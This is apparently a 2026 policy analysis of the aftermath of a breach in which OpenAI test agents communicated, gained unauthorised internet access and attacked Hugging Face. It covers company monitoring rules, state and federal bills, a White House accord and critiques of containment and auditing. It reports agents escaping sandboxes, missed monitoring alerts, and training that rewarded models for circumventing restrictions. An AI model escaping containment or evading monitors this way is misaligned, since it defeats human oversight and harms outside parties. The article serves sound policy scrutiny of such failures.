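OpenAI had missed several precursors. One of its teams noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the internal service that the agents had misused and restarted the tests, without realising how much the agents had been communicating. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed their role on 21 July.

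By 24 August, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had also announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026).

### What the companies changed

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and paused some training of its newest models. It now requires automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. The rule covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also set clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

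These changes directly address the missed warnings, but OpenAI can reverse them. OpenAI says some of them are a response to the abilities of its next model, Astra, as well as to the breach.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data.

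The review of the July breach fell well short of an air accident investigation. OpenAI limited it to one week of events and to the agents' behaviour, so the reviewers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. They took no payment, which helped their independence, but they could investigate only what OpenAI had agreed to, whereas an air accident board can examine maintenance without the airline's permission.

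### New laws, an accord and unfinished bills

On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. AI Central, a newsletter critical of AI companies, calls them the first state framework for independent AI auditing, although Illinois had already passed an audit requirement. Both bills dated from 2025. OpenAI opposed them until the day before Newsom signed.

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut down their systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day. Obernolte and Trahan's draft became the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national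 rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Senators from both parties seemed close to a bill of their own, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that they might introduce it the following week. The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

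That same day the White House signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being morally bound. Senator Josh Hawley wanted AI developers to face ordinary product liability. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026).

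The White House has since announced some deadlines for the accord. On 3 December it said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes as of Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

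| Measure | Origin | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models | Before the breach | Binding |
| California SB 53 | Before the breach | Binding |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July | State law, audits from 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Before the breach | Binding from January 2027 |
| OpenAI's monitoring and stopping rules | Mostly after the breach | Company policy |
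| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Bills from 2025, signed 9 September | State law |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September | Voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Announced 22 July, so probably drafted earlier | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft of 4 June | Not law, under revision |

### Was a warning shot without deaths enough?

The breach changed what companies did. OpenAI paused training and rewrote its procedures within weeks, which set its research back considerably. The evidence that the breach changed binding rules is much weaker. The main candidates are California's two laws, but legislators had already been working on both for over a year. The legislature had passed them by the time OpenAI changed its position, though that change may have made it easier for Newsom to sign them.

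AI Central's account of that week includes causes other than the Hugging Face breach, although it traces all of September's activity to the breach. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned with a public warning. The sponsors of the Senate bill cited Anthropic's disclosure that its models had assisted in weapons research. Amodei named the breach as one of two developments that had changed his mind.

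The November election is also hard to interpret. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined two issues, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Many may have cared more about electricity bills than about escaped agents.

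Axios reported in September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had begun its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The investigation is therefore not good evidence of the breach's influence either. Alabama's attorney general, by contrast, subpoenaed OpenAI in August specifically about Hugging Face.

Congress had not passed a law in response by the start of December, but fewer than five months had gone by. The 1938 drug law took about eight months after the elixir deaths, even with a bill already before Congress. It is too early to conclude that legislators need deaths before they act. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, warned that the breach might be the last warning shot anyone gets. If that guess is right, even a normal legislative delay would be dangerous.

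### Do the remedies fit the failure?

Critics argue that the proposed rules do not address what went wrong. Klonick argues that the breach was a control failure at an ordinary company that cut corners. OpenAI had turned safeguards off and built a leaky sandbox, then described the result as proof of how powerful its models were. An article in The National Interest (2026) similarly argues that each step behind the breach was a human decision somebody could have reviewed. AI Central adds that none of September's main proposals covers how companies build sandboxes, fix weaknesses in their own systems or run dangerous tests.

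OpenAI's own findings support much of this. The agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software from its public product. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. An earlier version of that monitoring existed before the breach, but OpenAI had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI has since improved it, partly with knowledge of what the agents did, so the estimate may overstate how well the earlier version would have worked.

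The criticism is strongest against the kill switch. OpenAI could already stop its tests in June, but it misjudged the alert and only began stopping them on 19 July. A legal duty to install a switch would not have corrected that judgement. Klonick is less fair to the rest of the bill, which would also require companies to report safety incidents, as she recommends.

She also argues that most AI rules do not cover a company's internal use of its models, where the breach happened. That is mostly right, but SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary restrict internal use that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", though a breach that did limited damage might not qualify.

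Audits suit this kind of failure better than AI Central acknowledges. An auditor who asked which tests ran without monitoring and who had the power to stop them might have found both problems in June. Klonick herself wants independent audits of containment and testing. A law that prescribed a particular sandbox design would match the July breach more closely, but it could easily become overfitted. Regulators could check any proposed rule against the failures at Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute.

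According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers do not expect security controls such as sandboxes to prevent similar incidents on their own as agents become more capable. OpenAI found that during training it had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their restrictions. A stronger sandbox would contain a model trained that way but would not remove its tendency to try to get out. Rules therefore need to cover training as well as testing, which is one reason METR wants investigators to have access to training data.

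### What would auditors check against?

Audits need criteria, and few exist for containing AI agents. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, both from 2023, cover AI risk management in general but do not specify how to isolate a model that is good at breaking into computers. Ordinary security standards cover networks and passwords, but their writers did not anticipate hundreds of agents sharing discoveries from inside a company.

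Security experts who reviewed OpenAI's report thought it left open which standards and controls the industry should adopt, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). One pending bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct NIST, the US standards agency, to write standards for using agents securely, with several layers of protection. Until such standards exist, auditors under the White House accord will probably have to judge companies largely by the companies' own standards.

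### Do the rules serve the companies?

AI Central claims that the companies responsible for the failure have largely written the response to it. Audits and embedded evaluators require lawyers and compliance staff, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Developers who publish their models openly may have no central organisation for an evaluator to join. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to win rules that protect them from competitors.

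The thresholds in the main proposals weaken this argument. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The Kill Switch Act would cover companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue. Small developers would be exempt from both, at least at first.

A better example of self-interest is the draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress, which builds on a framework it published in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require testing, outside reviews and incident reports, but would also override some state laws. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge that it could soon cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. That would probably prevent the administration from repeating what it did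 to Anthropic's models in June. Legal critics think the use of export controls lacked due process, which is a respectable argument for involving a judge, but the draft would still limit the government's power over Anthropic.

A rule that industry helps write can still be good. Boiler manufacturers helped write ASME's code for partly commercial reasons, and it still banned a dangerous joint. It matters more who can change the rules when companies dislike them. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other groups in asking the Senate to let the government set binding standards, to make independent audits mandatory and to leave states free to go further, none of which the White House accord does.

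### Is existing law enough?

*Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cyber laws are probably enough to govern AI. His view deserves some weight because the agents attacked his company, but he also has an interest in avoiding heavy regulation, since Hugging Face hosts models that other developers share openly.

Under existing law, the FTC can investigate deceptive practices, and a company harmed by careless testing could sue for negligence. But the main federal law against hacking applies to people who break in intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Two pending bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let victims sue the developers or operators of agents that hack them.

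In August, Delangue called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but was ambivalent about a kill switch, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. Klonick, OpenAI and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also support some form of mandatory incident reporting.

Existing reporting laws may not cover a breach like this one. OpenAI informed the European AI Office and the public, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. SB 53, for example, counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but developers could still have serious near misses that they don't have to report.
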